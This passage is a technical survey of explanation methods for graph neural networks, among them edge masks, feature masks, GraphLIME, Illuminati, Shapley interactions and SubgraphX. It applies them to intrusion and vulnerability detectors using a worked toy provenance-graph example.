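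PGExplainer also makes its masks more nearly discrete. During training it draws a random number ε between 0 and 1 for each edge and sets

m = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω) / τ)

As the parameter τ, called the temperature, approaches zero, m becomes either 0 or 1, and 1 is more likely when ω is large. But small values of τ make training harder, and Luo and colleagues found that fairly high ones worked well. They lower τ from 5 to 2 during training. Even at 2, an edge with a 50% chance of selection gets a mask between 0.25 and 0.75 in 80% of draws. Yuan and colleagues say this sampling largely alleviates the introduced-evidence problem, but that is hard to reconcile with such high temperatures.

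A trained PGExplainer explains a new input in one pass. Luo and colleagues report explanations up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer's, excluding training time. Its accuracy at recovering known patterns was up to 24.7% higher on graph-level tasks.

Such figures depend heavily on which pattern is chosen as the correct answer. Both papers explain predictions that a molecule causes mutations. Ying and colleagues count it as a success that GNNExplainer highlights a carbon ring along with nitrogen groups, but Luo and colleagues count the ring as an error because rings are common in harmless molecules too.

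Another drawback of the formula for ω in security graphs is that it uses only the nodes at the two ends of an edge, not the edge's type. The spawn and the pipe both run from W to S, so they would get the same score. GNNExplainer can score them differently because it keeps a separate mask for each edge type.

### GraphMask: a decision per edge and layer

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) introduces GraphMask, which also trains one network for all inputs but makes a separate decision for every edge in every layer. This matters because an edge carries a different message in each layer. Suppose a password file is linked to a shell, and the shell to the process under suspicion. In a two-layer detector, the file's features reach the shell in the first layer and the process in the second. The edge from the file to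 the shell matters only in the first layer, because the message it carries in the second reaches the shell but not the process.

Each edge has a gate z that keeps or drops its message:

new message = z × message + (1 − z) × b

Here b is a baseline vector that GraphMask learns for each layer. Replacing a dropped message instead of deleting it keeps the neighbour count unchanged, which matters in networks that normalise by that count. A small network computes z from the two nodes' representations and the message. The message depends on the edge type, so GraphMask can distinguish a spawn edge from a pipe edge.

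Training minimises the number of open gates, subject to a limit on how much the output may change. The gates follow the Hard Concrete distribution, which gives positive probability to exact zeros while still allowing gradient descent. In Schlichtkrull and colleagues' experiments, the gates ended up close to binary.

They also argue that optimising separately for each input, as GNNExplainer does, causes *hindsight bias*. An optimiser that is given the model's prediction can find a tiny subgraph that happens to reproduce it, even though the model used much more of the graph. They tested this with a model that compares the numbers of edges of two colours in a star-shaped graph. The model has to count every edge of both colours, so the correct explanation includes all of them.

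| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 100% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask, optimised separately for each input | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask, trained across inputs | 98.8% | 100% |

GNNExplainer typically kept one edge of the more common colour, because one edge of that colour and none of the other is already a majority. That edge is sufficient for the prediction, so the method optimised its loss as intended. But the explanation shows only the smallest set of edges that would give this label, which would mislead an analyst who wants to know which edges the detector used.

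The two receive edges in the example detector raise the same issue. GNNExplainer with its entropy penalty tends to keep one of them. GraphMask must keep both or drop both, because the endpoint and message information that enters its gates is identical for the two edges. It keeps both, since dropping them would change the score (unless the baseline b supplied an external address of its own).

Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a similar gap in a working question-answering model with three graph layers. GNNExplainer assigned 4.3% of its total score to the bottom layer, but disabling that layer cut the model's accuracy by 26%, while disabling the top layer cut it by 7%. GraphMask kept 27% of all edges, mostly in the bottom layer, and removing the rest changed accuracy by only 0.4%.

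Some GNNs compute a weight for each edge as part of their normal operation, but these weights can be a poor guide to which messages the model needs. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested this on a language model that scales every message by a learned gate. Dropping the 42% of edges with unusually low gates lowered performance by 16.1%, whereas GraphMask could drop 96% of the messages in such a model and lower performance by only 0.62%.

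### How masks relate to gradients

Learning a mask takes hundreds of runs of the detector, whereas a single backward pass gives the gradients for all edges. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods often produce nearly the same explanation.

Their central result about GNNExplainer is that, taking one edge at a time, the best mask value is 1 if raising the edge's weight anywhere between 0 and 1 always raises the output for the predicted label, and 0 if doing so always lowers it. The strength of the effect doesn't matter, so an edge that barely supports the alarm and one that dominates it both end up near 1, as long as the size penalty is weak.

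An edge that counts against the alarm gets a mask of 0, the same as an edge with no influence. An analyst who wants to know why a detector was unsure needs to tell the two kinds of edge apart. He, Rafiey and colleagues suggest running GNNExplainer a second time with the opposite label as the target, to find the evidence against the original label.

In one test, a one-layer network predicted whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. A rule that keeps the edges with positive gradients reproduced GNNExplainer's masks almost exactly, with a similarity of 0.998, where 1 means identical direction. On a four-layer network that measured distance from an infected node, the similarity was 0.847.

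The proof assumes that an edge's gradient keeps the same sign at every weight between 0 and 1. This held for most edges in networks that label nodes. In networks that label whole graphs, which include most malware detectors, almost every edge's gradient changed sign within that range. GNNExplainer's masks still resembled the positive gradients in those networks, but the proof does not explain the resemblance there.

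He, Rafiey and colleagues also show that gradients and deletion agree exactly if each layer has its own edge weights and the network is linear, with no nonlinear functions such as ReLU. The output is then a straight-line function of each edge weight within a layer, so the slope equals the drop in output when that weight goes from 1 to 0. The two methods may disagree if layers share a single weight m for each edge. For example, a message that crosses the same edge in two layers makes a contribution proportional to m², so the slope at m = 1 is twice the drop caused by deleting the edge.

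The proofs mostly cover linear networks with two labels, and they treat edges separately. They don't cover the receive edges in the example detector, because the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Still, anyone who proposes a slow mask-learning method for a detector should have to show that it beats a single backward pass. Soft masks remain in use. For example, *RAW-Explainer* (2025), which explains predicted links in knowledge graphs, multiplies each message by a learned mask value.

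### Explaining alerts from Kairos

In PROVEX, Dhanuka and Rastogi apply several of these methods to Kairos, a working intrusion detector that flags events whose type it predicts badly.

Kairos produces its own summary with each alert. *KAIROS* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated attack in which an intruder exploits a Firefox vulnerability, installs several malicious programs and, days later, scans the network from a hijacked mail process. The log contains 32.4 million edges. Kairos picked out groups of events that it had predicted badly and reduced them to a summary graph of 29 edges. The summary misses some steps of the attack and includes some events that the official account doesn't mention, but an analyst can read it in minutes.

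The summary shows what probably happened and which events had high errors, but not why the errors were high. That depends on earlier events nearby. A shell that reads a password file may be routine if a user's login started the shell, but very unusual if a web server did. In the second case, the read gets a high error because of the earlier spawn. Some steps that belong in any account of the attack also played no part in the alert. In the example detector, an attacker might have sent commands to S through the pipe from the web server, yet the pipe's edge score is 0.

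PROVEX starts from the 15-minute windows covered by an alert. In each window, it selects the 25 events with the largest prediction errors and runs GraphMask on each, modified to look for a small set of edges that preserves the high error. It combines the results into a ranking for the whole window. It then adds up the errors for each process, file or address and selects up to 20 suspicious ones. On the events that involve them, it runs GNNExplainer and VA-TGExplainer, which learns a range of plausible values for each edge's mask instead of a single value.

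Dhanuka and Rastogi tested GraphMask on one recorded attack, in which the web server nginx launched the shell bash. GraphMask gave that launch the highest weight (0.85), followed by the shell's access to a file in a temporary folder (0.79) and its connection to an outside address (0.72). Deleting any one of these three edges cancelled the alert.

In the reported evaluation of GNNExplainer, removing the selected edges lowered the model's probability by 0.82 on average, while keeping only those edges lowered it by 0.15. By these figures, the selected edges were largely necessary and nearly sufficient. But the test covers a single attack and includes no comparison with randomly chosen edges. The definitions are also inconsistent, since the description of the method measures changes in the anomaly score, while the evaluation measures changes in a probability.

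A more basic problem is that PROVEX sets GNNExplainer's target to the event's true type. The result of He, Rafiey and colleagues implies that GNNExplainer keeps the edges that make its target more probable, but Kairos flags an event because it gave the true type a low probability. As described, then, the explainer would favour the edges that made the event look normal, when the analyst wants the ones that made it look strange. VA-TGExplainer's loss has the same target. The modified GraphMask avoids this problem because it is designed to preserve the error itself.

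However, PROVEX loses the original GraphMask's protection against hindsight bias, because it optimises GraphMask afresh for each event instead of training it across many inputs. This approach resembles the variant that found only 26.2% of the relevant edges in the colour-counting test.

| Method in PROVEX | Seconds per event |
|---|---|
| GraphMask | 1–2 |
| GNNExplainer | 2–3 |
| VA-TGExplainer | 3–5 |

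These times are short enough to explain a selected alert, but not every event Kairos flags as unusual. Of 118,635 events in the test, 10,833 exceeded the error threshold, and explaining them all at 3 to 5 seconds each would take 9 to 15 hours. One explanation took about 30 seconds when the system ran out of graphics memory and fell back to the main processor.

Dhanuka and Rastogi also noticed that slight changes in a mask's starting values could change which edges were selected, especially where a provenance graph contained several redundant paths. They did not measure how often this happened. The example detector suggests the same behaviour, since nothing in the loss favours one address over the other. An edge missing from one explanation may therefore appear in the next, and an analyst cannot tell this from a single run.

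Their response, VA-TGExplainer, averages over many sampled masks, so it can give medium scores to two edges when either alone would be enough for the alarm. But PROVEX's rule of thumb labels edges scoring from 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate contributors, so these interchangeable edges would get the same label as two edges that each matter a little. The spread of each edge's mask values would convey some of the uncertainty, but the current version doesn't export it to the analyst's report.

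### Evidence that no edge score shows

An analyst can use edge scores to decide which recorded events or connections to examine. In provenance graphs, an edge is often the most useful unit because it corresponds to an action with a time and two participants. But the action may matter because of the participants' attributes, which an edge score doesn't identify. In the example detector, the read edge scores 1 only because the file has the feature "sensitive", and a read of an ordinary file would score 0. Kairos encodes file paths, program paths and network addresses, any of which could make an event look unusual, but Dhanuka and Rastogi left features out of PROVEX on the grounds that Kairos has few informative ones beyond the graph's structure.

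Edge-level explanations give no score to nodes without edges. This matters most for detectors that label whole graphs, because their readout pools every node, connected or not. A malware detector might rely mainly on the kinds of instructions in each block and hardly use the jumps between blocks. Its edge scores would then all be low, even though the instructions in the blocks triggered the alarm.

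Masks can also only weaken edges that exist. If a detector flags a program for never calling a function that legitimate programs normally call, the missing call has no edge to score.

Finally, a list of edge scores doesn't show how the edges work together. The spawn and the read each score 1 because the alarm needs both, but two edges that each added 1 to the model's score independently would get the same edge scores. The two receive edges each score 0, the same as the pipe, even though deleting both of them stops the alarm and deleting the pipe never does.

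## Feature-level explanations: which recorded attributes mattered

Feature-level methods change the attributes recorded for nodes, such as "sensitive" on the password file F, and leave the nodes and edges in place.

A graph's features form a table with one row per node and one column per feature. In the example, the rows are S, W, F, N1 and N2, the columns are "web-facing", "sensitive" and "external", and four of the fifteen cells contain a 1. A score for a whole column shows whether an attribute mattered anywhere in the graph, while a score for a single cell shows whether it mattered at one node.

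### One attribute everywhere, or at one node

When the "external" column is set to zero, f falls from 2 to 1 and the alarm stops, just as when both addresses are deleted. Zeroing the cell of N1 or N2 alone doesn't change f, so the column scores 1 while each of its cells scores 0. The column score picks up evidence that single-node tests miss, but it cannot show which address supplied it.

In GNNExplainer, Ying and colleagues learn a feature mask alongside the edge mask. The feature mask has one entry per feature and applies to every node in the explanation, which keeps the explanation short. For a malware graph with 7,000 blocks as nodes and 12 features, the shared mask has 12 entries, whereas a mask with a separate entry for each feature of each node would have 84,000.

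A learned column mask can still undervalue a feature that several nodes share. If the mask multiplies "external" by m, then e = 2m, and the score f stays at 2 until m drops below 0.5. A penalty on mask size will therefore push m down to about 0.5. By contrast, f falls as soon as the mask value for "web-facing" or "sensitive" drops below 1. A cut-off of 0.6 would then discard "external", although the alarm depends on it.

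In *ILLUMINATI*, He, Ji and Huang (2023) learn a separate mask value for each attribute at each node. They argue that the same attribute can have different effects at different nodes because the network's computation is nonlinear. In a program, the keyword `free` is harmless in most statements but matters a great deal in one that releases the same memory a second time.

The software library PyTorch Geometric (PyG) offers both kinds of mask in *torch_geometric.explain*, under easily confused names. The option "common_attributes" gives one value per feature. For the option "attributes", the library's test code, in Debian's *conftest.py*, requires the mask to have the same dimensions as the full feature table, so it has one value per cell. The documentation describes this option as masking each feature "across all nodes", which sounds like a shared mask.

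PyG also draws a bar chart of feature importance by summing the mask over all nodes, but this sum is not the column score. If the cell values came from zeroing one cell at a time, the bar for "external" would have length 0 + 0 = 0. On large graphs, small values can add up and hide a decisive cell. If a method leaves 0.05 in every cell, each feature's bar has length 350 over 7,000 blocks, and one decisive cell adds less than 1 to it.

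"Feature score" has a narrower meaning in *GraphSVX* (2021), which computes Shapley values for nodes and features together. To keep the two from overlapping, it scores only the features of the node whose label it explains and scores every other node as a whole. The example detector ignores S's own features, so all the feature scores would be zero and the credit for "sensitive" would go to node F.

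### What takes the place of a blanked feature

Zero is a poor replacement value when zero is evidence. Suppose a detector flags programs without a valid signature and records "signed" as 1 or 0. An unsigned program has a 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by any mask value. Masking the feature therefore doesn't change the output, so the feature that caused the alarm looks irrelevant.

Ying and colleagues noticed that masking overlooks important features with values near zero. Their remedy is to replace the feature with a random value Z, drawn from the values that nodes in the graph actually have:

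masked features = Z + (X − Z) × F

X is the original value and F is the mask entry. F = 1 keeps the original value, and F = 0 replaces it with the random one. The random value would sometimes turn an unsigned program into a signed one, and the resulting drop in the alarm score would show that the signature mattered.

Other methods use the feature's average, as *GraphSVX* does, or shuffle the column so that each node gets another node's value. The choice changes the scores of the example detector considerably:

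| Feature | Drop in f if set to 0 | If set to the graph's average | If shuffled (mean over all shuffles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| web-facing | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| sensitive | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| external | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

"External" drops to the bottom because two of the five nodes have it. After a shuffle, at least one of the two addresses is still external 70% of the time, and one is enough. Zeroing tests whether the detector depends on the feature at all, while shuffling tests whether it depends on these particular nodes having it. A feature that is common in the graph is less likely to pass the shuffling test.

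Navarro, Azizpour and Segarra (2025), in *Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks*, argue for measuring a feature's importance by how much accuracy a network loses when the feature's values are shuffled among all the nodes. This score describes the network's performance on a whole dataset, not one decision. Of the ways they compare to replace a feature's values, only shuffling keeps the full distribution of those values. They also ranked features by several measures and retrained networks on the top 2% or 5%. Ranking by shuffling gave the best accuracy, or close to it, on all eight of their datasets of papers, products and web pages.

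Zeroing a feature did worse, especially on networks of web pages in which links mostly join pages of different classes. Averaging a feature over such neighbours can mislead the GNN. Zeroing the feature for every node removes this error along with the useful information, so accuracy drops less and the feature seems less important than it is.

### Fitting a simpler model to the neighbourhood

Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *GraphLIME*, don't change the features at all. They fit a simple model that imitates the GNN near the node in question and read the important features off that model. The idea comes from LIME, an earlier method that fits a linear model to the predictions for slightly altered inputs. GraphLIME takes its data from the graph:

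1. Collect the nodes within N steps of the node to explain (two steps in the experiments).
2. Record each node's features and the GNN's prediction for it.
3. For each feature k, build a table K_k that shows how similar every pair of nodes is on that feature. Build another table L that shows how similar their predictions are.
4. Find weights β_k ≥ 0 that minimise ½ ‖L − Σ β_k K_k‖² + ρ Σ β_k, and report the features with the largest weights.

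A feature gets a large weight if nodes with similar values for it also tend to get similar predictions. The penalty ρ pushes the other weights to zero. The similarity between values a and b is exp(−(a − b)²/2σ²), which lets the method detect nonlinear as well as linear relationships. *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (2023) notes that the problem is convex, so the method always finds the best weights and gives stable results, unlike a mask that depends on its starting values.

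The example detector shows a weakness in GraphLIME, which compares each node's own features with that node's own prediction. The four neighbours of S have no incoming edges, so the detector gives them a score of 0, and S alone gets 2. S is also the only node without any of the three features. On the method's normalised measure of dependence, "external" scores 0.17, and "web-facing" and "sensitive" score 0.06 each. "External" ranks first because the nodes that have it raise no alarm. The measure doesn't distinguish features associated with higher predictions from those associated with lower ones, so the output would wrongly suggest that "external" supports the alarm.

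This matters less in the citation networks that Huang and colleagues used, where a paper's own words are strong evidence of its topic. In a provenance graph, a process may be suspicious only because of the files and addresses around it.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues added ten meaningless features to each node. GraphLIME and GNNExplainer almost never selected them, while LIME often selected one to four. In a second experiment, they marked 30% of the features as untrustworthy and tested whether explanations could reveal which predictions relied on them. With ten features per explanation, GraphLIME had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 95.3% on one network, compared with 89.3% for LIME and 77.6% for GNNExplainer.

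But this second test applied different rules to different methods. For GraphLIME and LIME, a simulated user distrusted a prediction if removing the untrustworthy features changed the output of a simple approximating model. For GNNExplainer, the user distrusted a prediction if the explanation contained even one untrustworthy feature. Ten features picked at random would include at least one about 97% of the time, so GNNExplainer's lower score may be largely due to the stricter rule.

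### Rules mined from many graphs

GraphLIME lists features but does not show which of their values matter. *ARM-Explainer* (Sharman and Hassini, 2025) produces rules that also give the direction of a feature's effect, such as "if a node has few neighbours, the network scores it highly". These rules describe a model's behaviour over many graphs, so they cannot explain a single alarm.

ARM-Explainer explains a GNN that looks for the largest clique in a graph, meaning the largest group of nodes that are all connected to each other. The GNN outputs each node's probability of belonging to it. Within each graph, ARM-Explainer divides the values of each feature and of the output into fifths. It then uses a standard algorithm for finding items that often occur together to search for rules that link a fifth of some feature's values to the top or bottom fifth of the output.

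On one collection of large, dense graphs, the strongest rule was that nodes in the lowest fifth by number of connections get a probability in the top fifth. It held for 49.9% of those nodes, about 2.5 times the 20% expected by chance. On graphs from Twitter, a separately trained network instead gave higher probabilities to nodes with many connections. A mask would mark the number of connections as important in both cases, but would not show that its effect was reversed.

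The rules show which features correlate with a high output, but the network may not use those features. When Sharman and Hassini gave the Twitter network more features, the number of triangles around a node replaced the number of connections in the top rule. The two numbers have a correlation of 0.98, so a rule about triangles would probably have fitted the original network almost as well, even though that network never received triangle counts as input.

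### Illuminati: masks for edges and features together

Illuminati is designed for security analysts, who want to know which lines of code to read, which connections between them matter and which keywords to look for. It uses GNNExplainer's objective and learns mask values for every edge and every feature cell together. As in GraphMask, random sampling pushes the mask values used during training towards exactly 0 or 1.

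It then combines the two kinds of mask into node scores. If m_ij is the mask of the edge from node i to node j, and a_i summarises the feature masks of node i, the message along that edge gets the score

message(i, j) = m_ij × a_i

A node's score is the larger of two results, one from combining its outgoing messages and one from combining its incoming messages. He and colleagues first considered multiplying a node's edge masks and taking a root, but then one unimportant edge can lower an important node's score. In the example, W has a spawn edge with a mask near 1 and a pipe edge with a mask near 0, so the product would be near 0. Taking the maximum over the edges avoids this.

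However, Illuminati still computes a_i as the geometric mean of a node's feature masks, which has the same flaw. In its code graphs, each node is a statement with 96 features that record whether particular keywords occur in it. If one keyword has a mask of 1 and the other 95 have masks of 0.1, a_i is 0.102, barely above the 0.1 of a statement with no important keyword. Illuminati can avoid the problem by learning one mask for all of a node's features, but then it no longer shows which keyword mattered.

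He and colleagues introduce the method with a short program that frees the same memory at line 9 and again at line 12. They expect a good explanation to contain both statements and the keyword `free`. GNNExplainer selected the edges from lines 4 and 5 to line 9 but none at line 12, so it missed the second `free`. PGM-Explainer, which scores nodes by blanking them at random, picked lines 5, 9 and 11 and also missed the second `free`. An analyst would have trouble recognising the bug from either explanation. However, the expected explanation is based on knowledge of the bug, and a detector could have flagged the program without using line 12.

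The main experiments avoid this assumption by rerunning the detector on what each explanation keeps. They cover two kinds of flaw in smart contracts (programs that handle money on a blockchain) and three kinds in C and C++ functions. In a reentrancy flaw, a contract sends funds before it updates the balance, so an attacker can withdraw repeatedly. The table shows how often the prediction stayed the same when the detector received only the three highest-scoring features for contracts, or the five highest-scoring for C and C++ functions.

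| Flaw | Shared feature mask (GNNExplainer) | Mask per node and feature (Illuminati) |
|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 74.3% | 92.7% |
| Infinite loop | 64.0% | 71.6% |
| Double free | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Use after free | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| NULL pointer dereference | 88.9% | 98.5% |

He and colleagues conclude that features should be scored individually at each node. The reentrancy result strongly supports this conclusion, but the shared mask did equally well on double free and slightly better on use after free. Part of the advantage may also come from Illuminati having more values to adjust. The code graphs have 32 nodes each, so Illuminati adjusts 3,072 feature values per graph, while GNNExplainer adjusts 96. More adjustable values make it easier to find some combination that reproduces the prediction, whether or not the detector relied on that combination.

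These percentages also depend on how a detector labels an empty graph. He and colleagues report that the contract detector labels it as vulnerable and the code detector labels it as benign. An explanation of a "vulnerable" contract can therefore pass the test even if it keeps almost none of the graph. They excluded graphs whose label matches this default when they measured the smallest part that preserves a prediction, but they don't mention doing so for the percentages above.

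### Structure or content

He and colleagues also ranked nodes using one kind of mask at a time. They kept half the nodes of each contract, or six statements of each function, and the original edges between them.

| Flaw | Nodes ranked by edge masks | By feature masks | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 83.4% | 67.4% | 93.4% |
| Infinite loop | 72.8% | 72.0% | 78.2% |
| Double free | 82.9% | 83.5% | 88.0% |
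| Use after free | 74.9% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| NULL pointer dereference | 80.2% | 95.5% | 97.3% |

Using both masks gave the best ranking for every flaw except use after free. The average for both is 87.6%, which He and colleagues compare with 77.3% for earlier methods. The 77.3% is an average over three methods, the best of which, PGExplainer, reached about 84%. The selected nodes were often unnecessary, since the detectors still made the original prediction for 49% to 72% of the graphs, depending on the flaw, when He and colleagues removed them.

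They interpret the difference between the first two columns as a sign that graph structure drives the reentrancy detector and that statement content drives the detectors for use after free and NULL pointer dereference. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment only compares two ways of choosing nodes. In both cases the detector received whole nodes, with all their features and the edges between them, so the experiment never tested it without structure or without content.

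An edge mask also reduces the content passed along that edge. In the example detector, edge masks and feature masks would both rank W and F highest, because a message needs both the right edge type and the right feature. Agreement between the two rankings would not show whether the detector depends on W, F or both, and here it depends on both.

A more direct approach is to scramble either the edges or the features and leave the other intact. Navarro and colleagues replaced the edges with random ones, replaced the features with random noise, or shuffled whole sets of features among the nodes. On five datasets of papers and products, networks still had respectable accuracy with noise as features, and so did a model that ignored the edges, so the edges and features were both informative. Accuracy was particularly low with random edges. On the three datasets of web pages, ignoring the links worked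 about as well as using them and sometimes better, and random links did much less harm than meaningless features.

The same experiment on a vulnerability detector would test He and colleagues' interpretation, although a scrambled program is unlike anything the detector saw in training. The result would also describe the detector as a whole and might not explain a particular alarm, since a detector that depends mostly on keywords can still raise an alarm because of one data-flow edge.

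Navarro and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of graph convolutional networks, which shows why a feature's importance is hard to separate from the effect of the edges. A feature that distinguishes the classes well on its own can make the network less accurate if many edges join nodes of different classes, because averaging over neighbours mixes the classes' values. Conversely, if most edges join nodes of the same class, the network can be accurate even with features unrelated to the labels.

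### Explanations that look right

In one of He and colleagues' case studies, a program uses memory after freeing it. Illuminati highlighted the lines that a programmer would point to, and He and colleagues concluded that the detector's reasoning matched human knowledge. But when the detector received only the highlighted parts, its probability for "vulnerable" fell from 0.980 to 0.014, so by this test the explanation is far from sufficient.

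The three other methods did no better on the same program, with drops of 0.973 to 0.980. The detector may have relied on many statements at once, or the selection may have been too small to outweigh its default prediction of "benign". Either way, the highlighted lines show where the bug is but not why the detector flagged the program.

A NULL pointer case had the opposite result. Illuminati selected the line that sets the pointer to NULL and a condition on line 6, but not line 7, which uses the pointer. To a programmer this looks like a mistake, yet keeping only the selected parts lowered the probability only from 1.000 to 0.997. He and colleagues trace the choice to the dataset, in which each vulnerable function has a benign counterpart. Both versions contain the statement on line 7, so it doesn't help distinguish them, but the `!=` in the benign version's condition does. The detector had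 learned how the examples differ instead of what makes code unsafe, and He and colleagues judged that it could not be trusted despite its high accuracy.

The keywords can also help diagnose false alarms. He and colleagues found that the detector flagged a harmless function because it treated calls to `printLine` as a sign that the program was using a variable. They recommend training on more programs that use a variable several times without freeing it. A node score would have highlighted the same lines without showing that the call itself caused the false alarm.

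Two reentrancy cases are harder to interpret. With only the highlighted parts left, the probability fell to exactly 0.659 in both contracts, from 0.991 in one and 0.845 in the other. It may be that the detector could not distinguish the two sets of highlighted parts. But it classifies even an empty graph as vulnerable, so 0.659 could also be close to its output whenever a graph contains little information.

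### Features without a meaning, or with the same one

Keywords make good explanations because an analyst can read them. Huang and colleagues state that GraphLIME requires every feature to come from the real world and be understandable to people. Many detectors don't meet this condition. When a provenance detector turns a file path into a list of numbers, an analyst learns nothing from a high score for the 17th number. The 64 compressed features of the malware detector described earlier have the same problem.

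Scoring all the numbers of one encoding together gives a readable answer, such as "the file path mattered", but doesn't show which part of the path mattered. To find out, one can edit the original text, encode it again and rerun the detector. If replacing a temporary folder with an ordinary one stops the alarm, the folder mattered. This takes more runs, and someone has to choose sensible replacements.

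Correlated features can make an explanation misleading even when every feature has a clear name. GraphLIME is designed to avoid redundancy, so if two features carry the same information, it tends to keep one and give the other a weight of zero. Suppose the sensitive files in a graph are exactly the files owned by the administrator, and the detector uses only "sensitive". The two feature columns are identical, and GraphLIME works only from features and predictions, so it may report "administrator-owned" instead. If an analyst then changes a file's owner to stop a false alarm, the detector's prediction will stay the same.

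Blanking distinguishes the two features here, since removing "administrator-owned" leaves the score unchanged. It fails if either feature alone is enough evidence for the detector, because each then scores zero, as N1 and N2 do.

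## Subgraph-level explanations: which parts act together

Keeping the edges with the highest scores can produce a subgraph, but each score describes only one edge and misses joint effects, such as that of the two receive edges in the example detector. To measure what a group contributes, a method has to add or remove the whole group and rerun the detector.

### Dividing the score among the edges

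Shapley values take every possible group into account. They come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are parts of the graph, and the payout v(T) is the detector's score when only the parts in the set T are present. With n parts in all, the Shapley value of part i is

φ(i) = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

The sum runs over every set T of other parts. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in T come before i. So if we add the parts one at a time in random order, φ(i) is the average change in the score from adding i.

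The players are the five edges of the example detector. Adding the spawn raises f by 1 if the read is already there, which happens in half of all orders, so the spawn gets 0.5. The read gets 0.5 for the same reason. Each receive edge also gets 0.5, because it raises f by 1 only when it is added before the other, again in half of all orders. The pipe never changes f and gets 0. The values add up to the detector's score of 2, as Shapley values always do when the empty graph scores 0.

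Deletion gave the receive edges nothing because it tests each edge only as the last to arrive. Shapley values correct that, but they create a new problem: the four edges that matter now look alike. The alarm needs both the spawn and the read, while either receive edge can stand in for the other. A further calculation separates the two cases. For two edges a and b, it compares their joint effect with their separate effects:

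interaction(a, b) = v(ab) − v(a) − v(b)

| Edges a and b | v(a) | v(b) | v(ab) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spawn, read | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| receive from N1, receive from N2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| spawn, receive from N1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| spawn, pipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A positive interaction means that each part contributes more when the other is present, and a negative one means that the parts duplicate each other. In most graphs the interaction depends on which other parts are present, so the Shapley interaction index averages v(T ∪ ab) − v(T ∪ a) − v(T ∪ b) + v(T) over all sets T of other parts, with weights like those above. Averaging doesn't change the values in the example, because no other edge affects either pair.

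*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) also uses a finer breakdown, the Möbius interactions. Each one measures what a set of parts contributes beyond the contributions of its smaller subsets. In the example, only four of the 32 sets of edges have a non-zero value: +1 for each receive edge, −1 for the two receive edges together, and +1 for the spawn with the read. These values again sum to 2, and they reproduce the detector's logic completely.

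The number of sets to check doubles with every added part. Muschalik and colleagues reduce it by using the structure of the network. If the readout is a sum or average followed by a linear layer, a set of nodes can have a joint effect only if they all lie within the message-passing range of a single node. For a molecule with 30 atoms, this cut the number of network runs from about a billion to 7,693. The network had correctly labelled the molecule as mutagenic, and the largest contributions came from interactions along the bonds of its nitrogen dioxide groups, not from the nitrogen atoms themselves. In another molecule, the largest positive Möbius interaction involved all six atoms of a carbon ring, so checking only pairs can miss important combinations.

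The shortcut would help less on provenance graphs. A process that touches 40 files has 41 nodes in its one-step neighbourhood, which gives over two trillion sets of nodes. Muschalik and colleagues also found that a nonlinear readout creates joint effects between nodes far apart in the graph, so the shortcut no longer holds.

### SubgraphX: searching for a group and scoring it as one player

One can look for a single important group instead of computing every interaction. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) does this with SubgraphX, which considers only connected subgraphs because scattered pieces are hard to interpret. An exhaustive search is infeasible because a process with 30 neighbours belongs to more than a billion connected subgraphs, and the exact Shapley value of each is a sum over all subsets of the nodes outside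 it.

SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The root of the tree is the full graph, and each step down removes one node:

1. List the subgraphs that result from removing one node and its edges. If the graph falls apart, keep the largest piece. To save time, try only 12 nodes, either those with the fewest connections or those with the most.
2. Score each of these subgraphs, then move to the one with the highest value of Q + λR√(ΣC)/(1 + C).
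3. Repeat until the subgraph is small enough, and credit its score to every step on the path.
4. Start again from the root. After 20 passes, return the best of the small subgraphs.

R is the score of the subgraph itself, and Q is the average score of the final subgraphs that earlier passes reached through it. C is the number of times the search has taken this step, and ΣC is the total for all steps from the same point. The second term shrinks as C grows, so the search tries less-visited steps early and returns to steps with high Q later.

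To score a candidate, SubgraphX treats it as one player and every other nearby node as a separate player. It draws 100 random sets of these other nodes. For each set, it runs the detector with and without the candidate, replacing the features of all absent nodes with zeros, then averages the differences in output. Scoring 12 candidates at one step down the tree can thus take 12 × 100 × 2 = 2,400 runs.

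"Nearby" means within L steps of the candidate, where L is the number of layers. This can be too narrow, because two nodes up to 2L steps apart can act together if both are within L steps of a third node. In the example detector, the network has one layer and W and F are two steps apart, so SubgraphX would blank F in every sample when scoring W alone. W would then get 0 instead of 0.5. Candidates that include S avoid the problem, because all the other nodes are neighbours of S.

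The example also reveals what the group score measures. The table treats S as always present and uses exact Shapley values.

| Nodes in the group, besides S | f with only the group | Drop in f without the group | Shapley value as one player |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, F | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N1, N2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W, N1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W, F, N1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| W, N1, N2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

W and N1 are unrelated, but as a group they score the same as W and F, so SubgraphX would have to choose among such groups arbitrarily. In the last two rows only one node is left outside the group, and the Shapley value is the average of the two columns before it. The group W, F and N1 is enough for the alarm. Removing W, N1 and N2 lowers the model's score more, even though that group is not enough for the alarm. A high group score can therefore reflect either that the group is enough for the alarm or that removing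 it lowers the model's score substantially.

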